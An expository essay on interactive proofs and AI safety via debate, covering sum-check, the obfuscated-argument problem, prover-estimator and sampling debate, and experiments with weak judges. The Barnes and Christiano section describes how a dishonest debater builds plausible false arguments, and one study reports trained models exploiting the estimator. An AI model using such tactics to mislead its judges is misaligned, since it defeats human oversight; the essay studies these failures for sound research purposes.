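In an interactive proof, a listener that can toss coins exchanges messages with a speaker that may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The listener works in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the claim's length. A speaker that follows the rules can convince the listener of a true claim, but any speaker has at most a small probability of convincing it of a false one, and the listener can reduce that probability by repeating the conversation.

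Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea that a weak listener can check a stronger speaker's claims by asking questions in 1985. Around 1990, a series of papers ending with one by Adi Shamir established that a listener can check exactly the claims that a program could decide with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Computer scientists write this result as IP = PSPACE.

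One of the main techniques lets the listener check a sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the sum is of 1 + 2x + y + 3xy over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The terms are 1, 2, 3 and 7, which add to 13, but the speaker claims 15.

1. The listener asks for the sum over y as a formula in x. The right answer is 3 + 7x, which gives 3 at x = 0 and 10 at x = 1. To support a total of 15, the speaker has to give a different formula, such as 4 + 7x.
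2. The listener picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 50, and substitutes it for x. The speaker's formula gives 354, but the right value is 353. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so at most one of the 101 numbers would have hidden the lie.
3. The listener sets x to 50 in the original expression and asks for the result as a formula in y. The right answer is 101 + 151y, whose values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 353. The speaker needs 354, and so offers 101 + 152y.
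4. The listener picks 20 at random for y. The speaker's formula gives 3,141. The listener works out the original expression for x = 50 and y = 20, gets 3,121, and rejects the claim.

The speaker's chance of escaping detection was at most 2 in 101. With 20 variables, a sum of this kind has 2²⁰ terms, or about a million, but the listener asks only 20 questions and evaluates the expression once. If the listener picks its random numbers from a billion possible values, the chance that it accepts a false total is at most 1 in 50 million.

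The speaker has almost no room for selection here, because each question has one right answer and nobody can predict the random numbers. The same method works for logic, since the listener can write "x and y" as xy and "not x" as 1 − x. The speaker does most of the computation, and even an honest speaker may have to add up all million terms.

### Two speakers and a disputed number

A second speaker can replace the random questions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for a human to judge directly. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them wins.

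One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose a claimant says there are 82,026 primes among the 2²⁰ numbers from 0 to 1,048,575, one more than the true count. At each step, the claimant must say how many primes are in each half of the disputed range, and a challenger names the half with the wrong count.

| Halvings so far | Disputed range | Claimant's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1,048,575 | 82,026 | 82,025 |
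| 1 | 0 to 524,287 | 43,391 | 43,390 |
| 13 | 0 to 127 | 32 | 31 |
| 16 | 80 to 95 | 3 | 2 |
| 19 | 90 to 91 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 91 | 1 | 0 |

The listener checks each time that the counts for the two halves add up, and checks at the end that 91 = 7 × 13. If the claimant had told the truth, the challenger could not have won, whichever half it named.

The claimant's counts have to cover every number in the range, so neither speaker here gains by leaving something out, the way two opposed speakers can when they take turns revealing terms of their choice.

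Irving and colleagues prove that if both speakers play as well as possible, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge need only read about log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

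### A flaw that nobody can find

The challenger won the debate about primes because it knew the right counts. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people on physics questions, and their *Debate update* (2020) describes what can happen when a challenger knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the error.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Quick tests show that it isn't prime. A dishonest claimant says it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Both speakers know that at least one of these statements is false, but a challenger who could reliably tell which could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range to search. If the challenger guesses instead, the chance that the remaining range still contains a factor is about one in a million after 20 halvings, and finding a factor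 of this size would take about a thousand halvings.

An honest argument can look much like a dishonest one to the listener. Both may have a great many steps, and a dishonest challenger can insist that one step of an honest argument must be wrong without saying which. Checking a few steps is unlikely to show the listener whether the argument is honest, because almost every step of a dishonest argument is right too.

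Barnes and Christiano doubted that the factoring example would cause trouble in practice, because an honest speaker could point out that the proof behind the primality test is much easier to inspect than a search for factors. Honest and dishonest arguments were harder to tell apart in their physics debates. Barnes and Christiano describe how a speaker can construct such arguments. The speaker picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the speaker soon has a collection of plausible false claims to build on.

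The earlier theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes speakers with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the speakers are limited to polynomial time, the listener can essentially trust only what it could verify from a written proof of manageable length. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) works within this limit and shows that an honest speaker with limited computing power can win, but has to write out the entire argument.

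### Pricing the speaker's claims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the challenger an easier job. Their challenger, the estimator, only has to say how likely each step is to be right, not find the flaw. It is like a listener with limited computing power who must assign probabilities to whatever claims a strategic speaker, the prover, puts forward.

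1. The prover answers a question "yes" or "no", and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high. It then splits the claim into q subclaims, using an agreed rule for combining their answers.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together with the rule, these imply a new probability for the claim.
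4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim.
5. After d levels, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

When the prover says "too low", it in effect buys a share in the claim at the estimator's old price and sells it at the new one. A share in the last claim pays $1 or nothing.

| Stage | Prover's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Opening answer | (1/ρ)^(d+1) × the estimator's probability for that answer |
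| Level k, counting down from d to 1, after saying "too low" | (1/ρ)^k × (new probability − old probability) |
| Judge's decision, after saying "too low" | 1 or 0, minus the old probability |

The prover's payoff changes sign if it says "too high" and is zero if it says "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The number ρ limits how much an argument may magnify errors in its subclaims. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so an honest prover can recover earlier losses.

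Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It splits the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The estimator knows that one range does, but has no idea which. It can price the main claim at 0 and each subclaim at 90 cents, and add that exactly one subclaim is false. These prices are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them. If the prover knows no more than the estimator and buys a share in one subclaim for 90 cents, the share pays $1 nine times out of ten, so the prover's average profit is zero.

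### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem covers both honest and dishonest provers. If an honest prover can answer every subclaim that comes up, and its argument never magnifies errors by more than ρ, its average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.

For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff over a given range of questions to:

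(fraction of questions the prover answers correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a margin that can be made as small as one likes, though a smaller margin takes more computing power. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest prover can count on 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover that is wrong on a fifth of the questions gets at most 0.0031 plus η. For honesty to be the better strategy, η has to be smaller than the difference, which is about 0.0008.

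The estimator needs a circuit that can query the prover's strategy at every gate. The circuit's size grows like q × 2^(3q) × n × d² ÷ η², where q is the number of subclaims per claim and n is the length of the question. Halving η makes the circuit four times as large, while going from five subclaims to ten makes it about 65,000 times as large. The method is therefore practical only if each claim has just a few subclaims.

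Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this estimator exists by starting with one that treats all combinations of answers as equally likely. Whenever the prover's strategy provides a test that can distinguish the estimates from the truth, they adjust the estimates to remove the difference, and they show that a limited number of adjustments is enough. Traders correct a logical inductor's prices in a similar way, but each adjustment here requires the true answers, so the proof doesn't show how to find the estimator.

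Training may not find it either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a language model with about a billion parameters to play the two roles on questions about long passages of text. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or produced uninformative debates. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the training method. Results from a model this small are weak evidence about larger ones.

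### Delicate arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related.

| Argument | Fewest errors that overturn it | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, all of which must hold | 1 of 10 | 10 |
| A majority of 99 studies, with 66 in favour | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |
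| A majority of 99 studies, with 50 in favour | 1 of 50 | 50 |

The theorem needs stability because without it the protocol can reject a correct argument. Suppose a prover's ten subclaims are all true and together establish its main claim. The estimator can quote the same prices as in the RSA example, with the main claim at 0 and each subclaim at 90 cents. The prover now makes a sure profit on a subclaim, but only 10 cents. If the estimator does the same over three levels, the final profit is a tenth of a cent. Raising the rewards enough to help this prover would also help one whose argument has a hidden flaw, so the protocol rejects both.

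Ordinary mathematical proofs are delicate in this way, because one bad step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and their own protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Their protocol might therefore suit the arguments short of proof that heuristic estimators are meant to evaluate, if those arguments don't depend too heavily on any one step.

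The first definition of stability in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) contained an error, which they corrected in a later version. Commenting on the paper's announcement, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether hidden flaws are a problem for this kind of debate. The stability requirement supports her caution, since many of the arguments that worried her and Christiano were long chains in which a few errors could be fatal.

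### Sampling instead of pricing

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same stable arguments without prices. The claimant splits a claim into subclaims and answers all of them. The challenger wins immediately if it can show that the argument is not ρ-stable. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

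Suppose a claimant says that 66 of 99 studies support a drug, when most do not. The claimant must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random finds an error with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. With ρ = 4 and three levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and 300 debates catch it about 99% of the time. Checking the full argument would mean examining 99³ claims, or nearly a million.

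This guarantee applies to each question separately, while the prover-estimator theorem limits only an average over questions. The challenger also doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if it can learn about the final claims only by asking the judge about them one at a time. When every split magnifies errors by at least ρ, a listener needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d such checks to be right at least 90% of the time. If the argument fails whenever a single step fails, the listener must check at least 80% of the final claims.

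Interactive proofs avoid this limit by using the formula that defines the terms. In the example with a false total of 15, the listener evaluated the expression at x = 50 and y = 20, although the sum has no such term. This is possible in formal mathematics because proof checking is a mechanical procedure that the listener can write as a formula. Li and colleagues consider this implausible for human judgement, since someone would have to "read the code" behind that judgement.

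### Tests with weak judges

Recent experiments give mixed results on whether debate helps real judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology. In the main comparison from their experiments with 507 people, accuracy rose clearly, from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, though guessing would have given 50%. Hearing a single adviser argue for one answer didn't help. When language models were the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker models whether stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles were correct, with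 a critic that could agree or disagree with the answers. Adding the critic raised a score that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings, and made no significant difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with having two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with the second method, but two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

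### What no question can settle

A speaker with enough computing power can use an interactive proof to convince the listener that a conjecture has no proof of a million symbols or fewer in Peano arithmetic (PA). The listener could never check this by reading every possible proof. So if the speaker doesn't produce a short proof, the listener need not be left wondering whether one exists. But no method of questioning can do the same when the proof can be any length.

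To see why, suppose a listener could question speakers in a way that always ended, usually accepted a theorem if the speaker answered well, and usually rejected a refutable sentence whatever the speaker said. Because the questioning always ends, it has only finitely many possible courses. A program could go through them all, with every possible result of the listener's coin tosses, and calculate how often the best possible speaker would succeed. It could then answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence without consulting a speaker. No program can do this, so no such way of questioning exists. A second speaker doesn't help, because the program can also work out the best strategy for each speaker.

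Questions can still reduce a troll's influence. If a speaker says "x implies y", the listener can ask whether PA proves y without assuming x. A proof of y would undo the statement's effect on the coin-flip listener's belief in an unrelated x. But the speaker may decline to answer, and if x is undecidable in PA, the listener still needs another way to assign x a probability.
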